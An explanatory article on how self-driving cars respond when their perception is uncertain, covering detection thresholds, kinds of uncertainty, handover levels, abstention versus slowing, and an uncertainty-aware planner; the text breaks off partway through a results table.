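# How self-driving cars act when their perception is uncertain: fallback, handover and minimal-risk stops

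## How a self-driving car perceives the road and what it can do when unsure

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which software does some or all of the steering, accelerating and braking. Sensors record the car's surroundings many times a second, a chain of programs turns those recordings into a picture of the road, and a planner picks a path through it. The term covers everything from driver-assistance systems, which hold a lane and a following distance while a person watches the road, to robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the best-known robotaxi fleet.

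A self-driving car is often moving while its picture of the road is ambiguous. Rain can blur a camera image, or a bin bag in the lane can look much like a rock. Engineers call the software "unsure" when its calculations support no single reading of the scene, or when the scene resembles nothing in its training examples.

### From sensor to brake

A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres a second. If a pedestrian steps off the kerb 60 metres ahead, the car will reach her in a little over four seconds unless one of them changes speed or direction.

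Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) can all detect a person on the road. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar captures three-dimensional shape, cameras read signs and the colour of traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and works through rain, fog or dust that hides things from a camera. The industry has long disputed whether cameras alone are enough, and Waymo is a party to that dispute.

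Perception is the software that turns these data into a list of objects, lanes and signals. Its core is an object detector, a neural network trained on labelled examples to draw a box around each object it registers. Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman, in *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, distinguish object detection from classification, which only names a category, and segmentation, which assigns a category to every pixel. For the pedestrian, the detector might output "person, 60 metres ahead, facing left, confidence 0.62". The confidence score runs from 0 to 1 and should express the probability that the box is right.

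A single image doesn't show how objects are moving. A tracker links each object's box from one frame to the next to estimate its speed and direction, and it fills in the occasional frame in which the detector misses the object. Filling these gaps matters because a missed detection can lead to a collision. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes a simulated run of Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, in which the detector registered a pedestrian and then lost the person for a few frames. The planner drew a new path as if the road were clear, and by the time the detector found the pedestrian again, it was too late to avoid a collision.

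The car then predicts how other road users will move. A pedestrian may carry on or turn back, so many predictors output several possible paths, each with a probability and a margin of error. The planner scores candidate paths for the car and picks the one with the lowest score, called its cost. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical formula as J = w₁L + w₂T + w₃S + w₄R, where L is the length of the path, T the travel time, S a penalty for jerky movement and R a penalty for collision risk. The weights w set how much each term counts. If the pedestrian will probably cross, R raises the score of every fast path, and the planner picks a slower one. A controller converts the chosen path into steering and brake commands, and the cycle starts again.

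Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, observe that most self-driving vehicles do not capture the uncertainty in what they perceive, even where some modules' outputs are highly uncertain. In the example, the planner would receive the label "pedestrian" without the 0.62. The researchers compared two nearly identical predictors, only one of which used the detector's class probabilities. On a dataset that includes those probabilities, that predictor's best guess of where other road users would be over the next three seconds was off by 0.63 metres on average, compared with 0.72 metres for the other. It also performed better in complex scenes in simulated driving.

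The steps are easier to see in some cars than in others. Tesla replaced its older code with an end-to-end network, according to *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI. A pure end-to-end network turns raw images directly into steering commands. Waymo has also merged many small modules into a few large models, but Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system that still produces explicit objects, predictions and paths, with a separate layer that checks each path before the car follows it.

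### Where to set the threshold

A detector also produces a great many faint candidate boxes, and a car that braked for all of them would never get anywhere. Engineers therefore set a confidence threshold and discard every box that scores below it. A high threshold produces missed detections, in which a real hazard never reaches the planner. A low one produces false alarms, and the car reacts to things that are not there. Some invented numbers show the pattern, for a batch of images that contains 100 real pedestrians:

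| Threshold | Pedestrians missed | False alarms | Cost if one miss = 1 false alarm | Cost if one miss = 4 | Cost if one miss = 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 3 | 43 | 163 | 763 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 13 | 28 | 73 | 298 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 31 | 37 | 55 | 145 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 67 | 69 | 75 | 105 |

No row has both the fewest misses and the fewest false alarms, so the choice depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, express this as a single setting, λ (lambda), the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss. Suppose a box has probability p of being a real object. Keeping it has a 1 − p chance of causing a false alarm. Discarding it has a p chance of causing a miss, which counts as λ false alarms. Keeping it is therefore better when p is above 1/(1 + λ), which is 0.5 for a λ of 1, 0.2 for 4 and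 0.05 for 19. The three cost columns reach their lowest values in the rows for these thresholds.

Hitting a pedestrian is surely worse than 19 needless slowdowns, which is a reason to lower the threshold further, but a lower threshold also produces more false alarms. Taylor and colleagues tested an unmodified YOLOv8x, a general-purpose camera detector. When set to miss no more than 20 per cent of objects, it produced 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image in fog, rain, snow and sand, and 43 to 117 at night. A threshold tuned on clear days missed 28 to 36 per cent of objects at night. These figures are for single camera frames. A production car with tracking and other sensors should filter out many of the false detections, but it faces the same trade-off. Bühler, Gaidon and colleagues (2020) warn in *Driving Through Ghosts* that swerving or braking for imaginary obstacles can itself be dangerous.

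The rule also assumes that p is a true probability. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) defines a detector as calibrated when predictions with a score of 0.8 are right about 80 per cent of the time. Neural networks often fall short of this, usually by being overconfident, and *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) names heavy rain and snow among the conditions that make the scores less reliable. The size of the error varies with the detector's design. In the tests in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather* (2026), lightweight detectors that process an image in one pass kept their scores more consistent across weather than heavier designs did. *Deep Learning-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which compares two detectors on traffic images, includes a result where a pedestrian was detected with 89 per cent confidence in the middle of the picture, where nobody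 was, and a threshold of 80 per cent would accept that detection.

Even perfectly calibrated confidence scores would leave a gap, because a detector scores only the boxes it draws. Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk (2025) point out in *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* that a conventional detector computes no probability that the road between its boxes is free. When it misses a pedestrian, it therefore doesn't give later programs even a low score to act on.

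### Two sources of doubt

Researchers usually divide uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. For example, a dark patch across the lane may be a shadow, fresh tar or a flat piece of black rubber, and all three can produce nearly the same pixels in a camera image. Even a network trained on a million shadows cannot tell them apart from that image alone. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge. A camera may capture a clear image of a toppled carnival float, but the model may not recognize it because its training data contained no carnival floats. Training on more examples would reduce this uncertainty, but that cannot happen in the few seconds the car has to respond.

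Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty in *JUCAL* by training several networks on the same task and comparing their outputs. The study covers text classifiers, but its definitions apply generally. If every network spreads its probability evenly over the options, like doctors who each feel too unsure to make a diagnosis, the uncertainty is aleatoric. If each network is confident but they contradict one another, like doctors with conflicting diagnoses, it is epistemic. The average is the same in both cases, so a single confidence score cannot show which kind of uncertainty is present. A single network also tends to stay overconfident far from its training data, so it may well label the float a truck with 0.95 confidence.

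In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) rendered road scenes in the CARLA driving simulator with 14 kinds of natural illusion, including reflections and tyre marks. Shadows reduced the accuracy of conventional lane-detection networks the most, by up to 7.20 per cent.

Textbooks call aleatoric uncertainty irreducible, meaning that more training data will not reduce it. A further measurement can, as Heiss and colleagues note. If lidar found no height at the dark patch, for example, that would rule out most obstacles. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty contradictory, and *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis, cites doubts about whether the two separate cleanly in large networks. An oddly shaped shadow, for instance, is both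 ambiguous and unfamiliar. For driving, the division is still a rough practical guide to whether another look, or another sensor, is likely to resolve the uncertainty.

### Declining to answer

In many other uses of machine learning, the standard remedy for either kind of doubt is abstention, which means the model gives no prediction when it is too likely to be wrong. Abstention, also called the reject option, goes back at least to 1970. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes such a model as a predictor, which produces an answer, plus a rejector, which releases or withholds it. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) matches the two kinds of doubt to two kinds of rejection. Ambiguity rejection withholds answers on cases near the border between classes, and novelty rejection withholds them on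 cases unlike the training data.

A model that can withhold answers is measured by its coverage, which is the share of cases it answers, and its error rate on those cases. If it looks at 1,000 X-rays, answers on 900 and gets 18 of those wrong, its coverage is 90 per cent and its error rate is 2 per cent. Withholding more answers usually lowers the error rate and always lowers the coverage. Withholding answers works for X-rays because a doctor can read the other 100, and because an X-ray looks the same an hour later. On the road the scene keeps changing, and only some cars have a person who can take over.

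### Who takes over: Levels 2, 3 and 4

What a self-driving car can do when its perception is uncertain depends on its automation level. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering association SAE International, defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (the system drives anywhere a person could). The levels that matter most here differ in who provides the fallback, meaning the response when the system can no longer drive as intended.

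At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, but the driver is the fallback and must watch the road throughout, ready to step in at any moment. SAE International does not count a brief lapse caused by a Level 2 system's design limits as a system failure. The driver is responsible for catching it, and the system does not have to give a warning first.

At Level 3 and above, the standard uses the term automated driving system (ADS) for a system that does all the driving within stated conditions. Those conditions, called its operational design domain (ODD), are the kinds of road, speeds, weather and light it is designed for. At Level 3 the person in the driver's seat need not watch the road but must be ready to take over on request. SAE International expects the system to keep driving for at least several seconds after making the request. At Level 4 the system handles the fallback itself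 and must be able to bring the car to a stop without help, and anyone on board is a passenger. The level applies to the feature in use, so one car can offer Level 2 on city streets and Level 3 in a motorway traffic jam.

The edge of an ODD is not always clear. SAE International gives the example of a Level 3 motorway system that needs visible lane lines. If the paint fades for a short stretch, the system keeps driving using its map or the car in front, but if the lines stay hidden for longer, it prompts the person to take over.

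Fallback in this sense is the response to a system failure or an exit from the ODD. At Levels 3 and 4, dealing with a detection the car is unsure about on an ordinary street inside the ODD is part of normal driving, so the planner has to handle most perceptual uncertainty before fallback becomes relevant.

### What an unsure vehicle can do

Chen and colleagues argue that a self-driving car's uncertainty about what it perceives matters only if resolving it would change the car's plan. Their software plans a path for each of several possible scenes, varying the uncertain object's position or type. If the path hardly changes, the software doesn't try to resolve the uncertainty. When the uncertainty does affect the plan, the car can look again, slow down, steer around the object, hand control to a driver, ask a remote human, or stop.

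An unsure car can look again by waiting for the next few frames, taken from closer up, or by checking the lidar against the camera. It can also use a slower, more capable model. In Chen and colleagues' system, the car keeps control and sends hard cases to a large model in the cloud. In simulation, this halved the number of unnecessary requests compared with sending them at fixed intervals. Waymo runs a slower model of this kind alongside its fast perception. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning beside a lane that is technically clear, and the slow model can prompt the car to turn round or take another route.

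Slowing down gives the car more time for everything else. At 25 km/h instead of 50, it takes twice as long to reach the dark patch and needs about a quarter of the distance to brake. Steering around the patch takes less time but requires a free lane alongside, and the lack of a detection box there is weak evidence that the lane is free.

Handing over requires a person who can drive. A Level 2 driver is already supervising, while a Level 3 system has to ask its user to take over, a request that UN rules call a transition demand. A robotaxi has no driver on board to ask, but it may have remote assistance, in which a distant human supplies information or advice while the vehicle still drives itself. In SAE International's example, a car stops for an object that looks too large to drive over, and the assistant sees through the car's cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed.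 Remote assistance differs from remote driving, in which the distant person steers and brakes.

A self-driving car stops as a last resort. Yatbaz and colleagues describe monitors that check the perception software for errors. Their alerts can trigger a handover at Level 3 or a minimal risk manoeuvre at Level 4, which is the automated action that ends a trip the system cannot continue. The manoeuvre aims at a minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, though standards differ on what that state must guarantee. The car may pull on to the shoulder with its hazard lights on, or stop where it is in a lane open to traffic.

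## The argument that a car may not abstain: the shadow on the road

When a model abstains from classifying an X-ray, a doctor can read it instead. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions*, Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues (2025) argue that a self-driving car has no comparable alternative, so its developers should choose a model that gives a definite prediction.

They compare two image classifiers. One sorts drone photographs of crops into healthy, bacterial, fungal and viral. If a photograph is ambiguous, the classifier can abstain and a person can examine the picture. The other works in a car on a crowded city street and has a fraction of a second to respond to pedestrians, traffic signals and other vehicles. They write that this classifier cannot abstain, because a failure to act could cause an accident. In their appendix, they apply this to a shadow on the road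 and say the car must not be uncertain about it, because "we must decide whether to stop or not". They accept that a decisive model will sometimes be wrong. Manchingal repeats the argument and the shadow example in the thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning*.

It is hard to dispute that a moving car has no neutral option. The car keeps moving while its software returns nothing, so holding the same speed has consequences whether or not any program chose it. But it is disputable whether, because the car has to act, the model that classifies the patch must also be definite about what the patch is.

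### A score that counts vagueness as a cost

The paper is mainly about comparing classifiers whose outputs take different forms. An ordinary network gives one list of probabilities. A deep ensemble, which is a group of networks trained separately on the same task, gives several lists, and other designs give ranges or attach probability to groups of classes. Manchingal and colleagues convert every output into a credal set, meaning a set of probability distributions that the model leaves open. For an ordinary network the set contains a single distribution. They then score each prediction, with lower scores being better:

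E = d(y, ŷ) + λ·NS

The term d(y, ŷ) is the distance between the true answer y and the prediction ŷ, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which here equals −ln of the probability given to the correct class. If the prediction is a set, the distance is measured from the corner of the set closest to the truth. NS is non-specificity, a measure of how vague the prediction is, and λ sets how heavily vagueness is penalized. This λ is unrelated to the one in Taylor and colleagues' threshold rule.

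Non-specificity has its own formula:

NS = Σ m(A) ln|A|

The sum runs over all groups A of classes. The mass m(A) is the belief that a model assigns to group A as a whole, without dividing that belief among the group's members, and |A| is the number of classes in the group. Mass on a single class adds nothing, because ln 1 is 0. With ten classes the maximum is ln 10, or about 2.30, which a model reaches by putting all its mass on the group of all ten.

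Suppose an ensemble has two networks and two classes, shadow and obstacle. One network gives the patch a 0.1 probability of being an obstacle and the other gives it 0.7. Both give at least 0.1 to obstacle and at least 0.3 to shadow. The remaining 0.6 goes to "shadow or obstacle", so NS is 0.6 × ln 2, or 0.42. If the patch turns out to be an obstacle, the closest distribution in the set is the one that gives obstacle a probability of 0.7, and d is 0.36. Averaging the two networks into a single probability of 0.4 would raise d to 0.92 but lower NS to 0.

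| Output for the same patch | d | NS | E at λ = 0.1 | E at λ = 1 | E at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two networks kept as a set | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 1.19 |
| The two networks averaged | 0.92 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

At λ = 2 the average wins, although nothing about the networks or the patch has changed.

Manchingal and colleagues recommend a low λ for the crop classifier, because a person can deal with its vague answers, and a high λ for the car. They use the score only to choose a model before deployment. λ plays no part once the car is driving, and the chosen model's training determines how vague or precise it is about each patch.

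### The tests on small pictures

Manchingal and colleagues ran their experiments on three standard image collections and used no driving data. MNIST consists of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 consist of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories. On CIFAR-10 they ranked six models that can give imprecise answers. A deep ensemble of 15 networks had the best average score at every λ from 0.1 to 0.9. At λ = 1.0 it came third with 0.415, behind a random-set network with 0.407 and a Bayesian network with 0.409. The random-set network, which Manchingal and several of the same colleagues had developed, predicts belief in groups of classes. The Bayesian network draws many predictions from a range of plausible settings of its parameters. Manchingal and colleagues take the change of order as a sign that these two models do better in high-risk uses such as driving.

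The gaps at λ = 1.0 are too small to support that. The three scores vary from image to image, with standard deviations of about 0.8 to 1.9. (The paper gives two standard deviations for the random-set network, 0.500 and 1.900, and only the larger one fits the spread of its distance term.) Each average over 10,000 test images is therefore uncertain by roughly 0.01 to 0.02, while first and third place are 0.008 apart. The order becomes clear at higher values of λ. The last column of this table shows this by applying λ = 2, the high value in the paper's own worked example, to the CIFAR-10 averages.

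| Model on CIFAR-10 | d | NS | E at λ = 0.1 | E at λ = 0.5 | E at λ = 1 | E at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble, kept as a set | 0.031 | 0.385 | 0.069 | 0.223 | 0.415 | 0.801 |
| Bayesian network, kept as a set | 0.243 | 0.166 | 0.259 | 0.326 | 0.409 | 0.575 |
| Random-set network | 0.398 | 0.009 | 0.399 | 0.403 | 0.407 | 0.416 |
| Deep ensemble, averaged | 0.195 | 0 | 0.195 | 0.195 | 0.195 | 0.195 |

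The main ranking omits the bottom row because it excludes models that give a single list of probabilities. A fuller ranking in the appendix includes that row, and the averaged ensemble comes first at every λ from 0.5 upwards. Its accuracy, 93.77 per cent, is the same as that of the ensemble kept as a set. So if a developer follows the advice and sets λ high for a car, the best choice on these figures is to average the 15 networks and discard the record of how much they disagreed. But that record is the ensemble's evidence of epistemic uncertainty, which a car would need when facing something unlike its training data.

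The ranking also depends on how the score's components are measured. When Manchingal and colleagues replaced the Kullback-Leibler divergence with a similar distance measure, the random-set network ranked first from λ = 0.2. When they kept the divergence but measured vagueness differently, it ranked last at every setting.

How a model behaves on the images it gets wrong also matters. The ensemble's average non-specificity was 0.31 on correctly classified images and 1.57 on misclassified ones, so its predictions tended to be much less precise when they were wrong. The random-set network's figures were 0.004 and 0.076. A carefully tuned monitor might detect that proportionally large rise, but both values are close to complete precision on a scale that goes to 2.30. The random-set network's average distance from the truth on its errors was 5.56, the largest of any model in the test and equivalent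 to giving the correct class a probability of about 0.4 per cent. In *Epistemic Deep Learning*, Manchingal describes incorrect and highly confident predictions as the worst kind, yet a high λ favours the network whose errors most resemble them.

The thesis also acknowledges that the score may discourage a model from expressing full uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs, and that it is much less useful when familiar and unfamiliar inputs are mixed. City streets mix the two all day, as when a carnival float appears among parked vans, and nothing labels which inputs are unfamiliar.

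### Precision without a decision

Suppose a model gives the dark patch a probability of 0.5 of being a shadow and 0.5 of being an obstacle. All its mass sits on single classes, so its non-specificity is zero and λ does not affect its score, which is ln 2, or 0.69. Now suppose a second model puts all its mass on "shadow or obstacle". That set contains the truth either way, so d is 0, and the model's score is 0.69 × λ. The two models tie at λ = 1. At λ = 2 the first model has the better (lower) score, 0.69 against 1.39, although neither model has identified the patch.

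This is because non-specificity rises with epistemic uncertainty but not with aleatoric uncertainty, which makes up most of the doubt about a dark patch. A very well-trained model might correctly return a precise 50/50 for the patch. Raising λ removes vague models from the shortlist but does not reduce the aleatoric doubt in Manchingal and colleagues' example.

The score also treats all errors alike. For a given probability on the correct class, mistaking an obstacle for a shadow adds as much to d as mistaking a shadow for an obstacle. Manchingal and colleagues advise developers to consider the risks of wrong predictions when they set λ, but λ only sets the penalty for vague predictions. It cannot make a missed pedestrian count for more than a needless stop, and whether a car should brake depends on that comparison.

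### Who or what abstains

*Abstaining Machine Learning* (Schuster, 2024) treats abstention as an output that a classifier can give to a question, alongside the answers on its list. The paper covers only systems that answer questions and excludes robots, which act physically.

A self-driving car has both a classifier, which identifies the patch, and a planner, which chooses a path and a speed. The classifier can abstain while the planner still chooses, with "unknown object, 60 metres ahead" as one of its inputs. So the car still responds to the patch, unless its designers have written a planner that treats an unknown object as no object. That would be dangerous, and Manchingal and colleagues are right to worry about it. The remedy is to change what the planner does with an unknown object, and some planners are built to take uncertainty as an input.

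Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, describes an agent that cannot see the true state of the world, only an observation. It works out the probability of each state and takes the action with the highest average utility. One possible action is to abstain, such as by passing the case to a person or to a larger model in the cloud. The utility of abstaining can be a fixed penalty or the utility of whatever the person or larger model then does. The agent may also have a "safe" action, which never gives the best result but guarantees a known one in every state that fits the observation. For a car, slowing down comes close to this, though it guarantees less. Once such actions are available, the decision depends on the average utility of each option rather than on whether the car may abstain.

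Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) gave driving as a reason to abstain in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, eight years before the paper by Manchingal and colleagues. They imagine a driving network that can tell when it does not know how to respond, disengages in advance and alerts the human driver, who they hope is awake. In their method, a developer sets a tolerable error rate, and an algorithm searches for the confidence threshold that keeps errors below it with a chosen probability, which was 99.9 per cent in their tests. On CIFAR-10, the method kept errors below 1 per cent while answering about 79 per cent of the images, and below 2 per cent while answering about 85 per cent.

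Geifman and El-Yaniv did not test on driving data either, and their figures imply that the driver would have to take over for one image in five, which nobody could do. Their guarantee also assumes that new images come from the same source as those that set the threshold, and the first snow of the winter breaks that assumption. Still, the two papers disagree less than they seem to, because Geifman and El-Yaniv assume a driver who can take over and enough time to alert them, while Manchingal and colleagues picture a car without either. A robotaxi never has such a driver, so it has to act on its own when the system withholds an answer.

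### Waiting as a form of abstention

A car gets a better view of a patch on the road as it approaches, so it can withhold an answer at first and give one later. Research on vehicle networks has measured the benefit of delaying an answer in this way. In these networks, cars send each other hazard reports by radio, and a car that receives reports of a flood or a crash has to judge whether the event is real, since the sender may be malicious or mistaken. Most earlier schemes forced the car to answer yes or no. One treated an undecided car as unacceptable, and another rejected waiting for confirmation as too slow, which is close to the argument about the shadow.

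*From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut, 2026) presents CREST, a scheme that can postpone the decision. CREST gives each report a weight between 0 and 1, the product of the sender's trustworthiness, the sender's closeness to the event and the report's freshness. It then combines the reports into three shares: event real, event not real, and don't know. Conflict between reports adds to the don't-know share. The car decides only if the first two shares differ by at least 0.10. Otherwise it waits and recalculates every second.

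Suppose one report of weight 0.5 describes a flooded road and another of weight 0.45 describes it as clear. The combined shares are 0.275 for a flood, 0.225 for a clear road and 0.5 for "don't know". The margin between flood and clear is 0.05, so the car waits. A rule that forced a decision would already have sent it on a detour. If a third report, of weight 0.4, also describes a flood, the share for a flood rises to 0.475, the share for a clear road falls to 0.135, and the car decides that the flood is real.

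Some cars are still unsure whether a hazard is real when they reach it. Abasıkeleş-Turgut compared three rules for these cars, which were to keep to the route, act on whichever answer has slightly more support, or treat the hazard as real. The simulation used a street grid with 14 kinds of attack and up to 40 per cent of vehicles sending false information.

| Rule | Missed hazards per 1,000 encounters | Needless detours per 1,000 encounters |
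|---|---|---|
| Forced yes or no | 100.1 | 94.8 |
| Wait, then keep to the route if still unsure | 136.9 | 65.9 |
| Wait, then act on the best guess | 96.1 | 81.0 |
| Wait, then treat the hazard as real | 84.5 | 123.2 |

The forced rule combined the reports in the same way, and the only difference was that it never waited. Waiting and then guessing made fewer errors of both kinds. Waiting and then doing nothing missed many more hazards than the forced rule, which supports the concern that failing to act can cause harm. The gain came from deciding later, with more evidence, and the decisions came only about one metre closer to the event on average.

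These results apply only partly to the shadow. The simulated cars had to choose a route more than 250 metres from the event, while a car that sees a patch 60 metres ahead has only a few seconds. New reports also came from different senders, whereas a camera's next frame comes from the same camera. If a shadow looks like a rock in one frame, it may well look like a rock in the next, so ten frames provide much less evidence than reports from ten senders. A second sensor or a different angle adds more. The robot system in *SafeVantage* (2026) moves to collect views from other angles, within a fixed limit on actions and travel, and only then answers yes, no or "abstain" when asked whether an object is present. A car in its lane can change its speed but has little room to change its angle.

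### What each option costs

Manchingal and colleagues describe a choice between stopping and not stopping, and leave out slowing down. A small example with invented penalties shows how much difference slowing down makes. Let p be the probability that the patch is an obstacle.

| Action | Cost if it is a shadow | Cost if it is an obstacle | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000p |
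| Brake hard | 10 | 0 | 10(1 − p) |
| Slow gently | 2 | 52 | 2 + 50p |

The 1,000 is the penalty for a collision. The 10 is the penalty for a needless emergency stop, such as braking sharply for an apparent shadow, which jolts the passengers and creates danger from traffic behind. Gentle slowing always has a penalty of 2 for lost time, plus 50 if there is an obstacle, because the car must then brake harder and a small risk remains.

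Slowing is better than keeping speed when 2 + 50p is less than 1,000p, that is, when p is above 2/950 (about 0.2 per cent). It is better than hard braking when 2 + 50p is less than 10(1 − p), that is, when p is below 8/60 (about 13 per cent). Between those two values, slowing is the best of the three.

If slowing is not an option, the car has to choose between keeping its speed and braking hard. It should switch to braking hard at p = 10/1,010, or about 1 per cent. This follows from the threshold rule in the section on perception, with a miss counted as 100 times as bad as a false alarm. At that point both options have an average loss of about 10, compared with 2.5 for slowing.

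| Probability of an obstacle | Keep speed | Brake hard | Slow gently | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 10.0 | 2.1 | Keep speed |
| 1% | 10.0 | 9.9 | 2.5 | Slow gently |
| 5% | 50.0 | 9.5 | 4.5 | Slow gently |
| 50% | 500.0 | 5.0 | 27.0 | Brake hard |

If there is a 5 per cent chance that an apparent shadow is something else, a classifier that must choose one label will output "shadow" and be right 19 times out of 20. A car that acts on the label alone will keep its speed, at an average cost of 50, which is eleven times the cost of slowing. At 50 per cent, neither label is more likely, yet the right action is obvious. The car can choose an action from a probability and a set of costs, without a firm label.

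In this example, vagueness about p matters when the range of estimates includes a point where the best action changes. If an ensemble's estimates range from 15 to 95 per cent, non-specificity is high, at 0.55, but hard braking is best across the whole range. If they range from 0.1 to 1 per cent, non-specificity is only 0.006, but the range includes the point at which the car should switch from keeping its speed to slowing. A score that adds up non-specificity over a test set does not separate cases where vagueness affects the decision from cases where it doesn't. Chen and colleagues similarly argue for resolving uncertainty only if doing so would change the plan.

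Even an answer that rules out neither possibility can be enough to act on. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) consider a decision maker who wants a minimum result guaranteed with a chosen probability. They prove that a suitably designed set of possible labels contains all the information this decision maker needs, and that the best rule is to pick the action whose worst outcome within the set is least bad. If the set is "shadow or obstacle", the worst-case losses are 1,000 for keeping speed, 52 for slowing and 10 for hard braking, so the car brakes hard.

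However, with these costs the rule never leads the car to slow for the patch rather than keep going or brake hard, because it depends only on the worst cases, not on how likely they are. With p at 5 per cent, a decision maker who tolerates a 10 per cent chance of falling short of the guarantee can leave "obstacle" out of the set and keep going, while one who tolerates only 1 per cent has to include it and brake hard.

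Any such calculation depends on the costs, and Geifman and El-Yaniv doubt that anyone can set them sensibly. They avoided costs in their own method partly because it is so hard to assign one to the disengagement of an autopilot. Some of the conclusions here change little with the costs. If a collision costs 10,000 instead of 1,000, slowing becomes worthwhile from a probability of 0.02 per cent, and the upper limit stays at 13 per cent. If a needless emergency stop costs 100 because a lorry is close behind, slowing remains best up to about 65 per cent.

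In *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), one expert recommends acting early even when the car is not certain that a pedestrian or cyclist is there. The study also includes a caution about hesitation, since staying behind another vehicle may pose little risk at first, but the risk can grow as the surrounding traffic changes. But a car that slowed for every dark patch on a sunny avenue would incur the penalty of 2 many times over and would surprise the drivers behind it. The car should therefore assign most shadows a probability well below 0.2 per cent, and whether it does depends on how good its perception is.

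Slowing is a good option only while there is room for it. The figure of 50 in the example applies when the car can still stop comfortably after getting a better view of the patch. Closer to the patch, gentle slowing prevents fewer collisions and the figure rises. At 500, slowing is best only when the probability of an obstacle is between 0.4 and 1.6 per cent, and at about 800 it is never best. The car must then either brake hard or drive on, the choice that Manchingal and colleagues describe. Even then it does not need a definite classification, because braking hard becomes the better option at a probability of about 1 per cent, far below the point at which "obstacle" becomes the likelier label.

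## Planning systems that slow down when perception is uncertain

The calculation about the dark patch assumed that the probability of an obstacle was already known. In a moving car, one program has to estimate that probability many times a second, and another has to use it to choose a path and a speed before the scene changes. Researchers have tested several such systems in simulators, on small robots and on a race track, but none of the tests described here took place in public traffic.

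### Turning five detectors into one number

*SOTIF Entropy* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that links the detector to the steering. SOTIF, or "safety of the intended functionality", is the industry's term for avoiding risk from a system that has no fault but is not good enough for the situation, as when camera software cannot separate a white lorry from a bright sky. Earlier monitors did not cover this risk. In 2012, for example, the Stadtpilot project's car in Braunschweig reduced its functions based on measurements such as rainfall, temperature and tyre speed, which could not show whether a neural network had misinterpreted the scene.

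Peng and colleagues trained a small camera detector, YOLOv5s, five times on the same images. Each copy started from different random settings and saw the images in a different order, so the five differ slightly. On every frame each copy draws its own boxes, and a clustering step groups the boxes that overlap closely and share a label. The software then computes an entropy for each group:

E = −Σ [p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)]

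E* = E × [1 + 0.1 × (5 − d)]

The sum runs over the 11 categories the detector can recognize, and p is the average probability that the object belongs to the category. A category adds nothing when p is 0 or 1 and adds most when p is 0.5. In the second line, d is the number of networks in the group, and the result rises by 10 per cent for each missing network.

Suppose the average probabilities for an object are 0.5 for "person", 0.5 for "traffic cone" and 0 for the rest. With natural logarithms, E is 1.39. If all five networks are in the group, E* is also 1.39, which counts as medium uncertainty because it lies between the thresholds of 1.2 and 1.6. If only two are in the group, E* rises to 1.80, which counts as high. Peng and colleagues present the number as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, but a picture that looks ambiguous to all five networks raises it too. That is probably not a problem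 for a planner, since the car should leave more room in either case.

The planner surrounds each object with a "potential field", a zone in which a path costs more the closer it comes to the object. Every 0.033 seconds, an optimizer picks the steering and drive force that give the cheapest path over the next moments, a method known as model predictive control. The field for a person is larger than the field for a traffic cone because a person may step sideways. Uncertainty changes the size of the field for an object that the detector has labelled a cone:

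| Uncertainty | Length of the field | Width of the field |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 m | 0.5 m |
| Medium (same as for a person) | 15 m | 1.5 m |
| High | 23 m | 2.5 m |

### The street sweeper and the traffic cone

To test their system, Peng and colleagues filmed a person in a street sweeper's striped uniform, which resembles a traffic cone. The detector usually recognized him when he stood upright, but often labelled him a cone when he squatted or sat on the road. In one 538-frame video, the system's warnings were right 97.71 per cent of the time. On a separate set of more than 1,000 difficult images, with rain, snow, poor light and odd objects, it identified 90.0 per cent of the perceptual risks, with a false alarm rate of 10.8 per cent.

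They then fed the detections into a hardware-in-the-loop test, in which a real controller exchanges signals with a computer that simulates the car. The simulated car drove at 15 metres a second (54 km/h) towards a sweeper near the middle of the lane. The baseline planner received only the label, and the new planner also received the uncertainty level.

| Label during the approach | Uncertainty | Baseline planner | Planner that used the uncertainty |
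|---|---|---|---|
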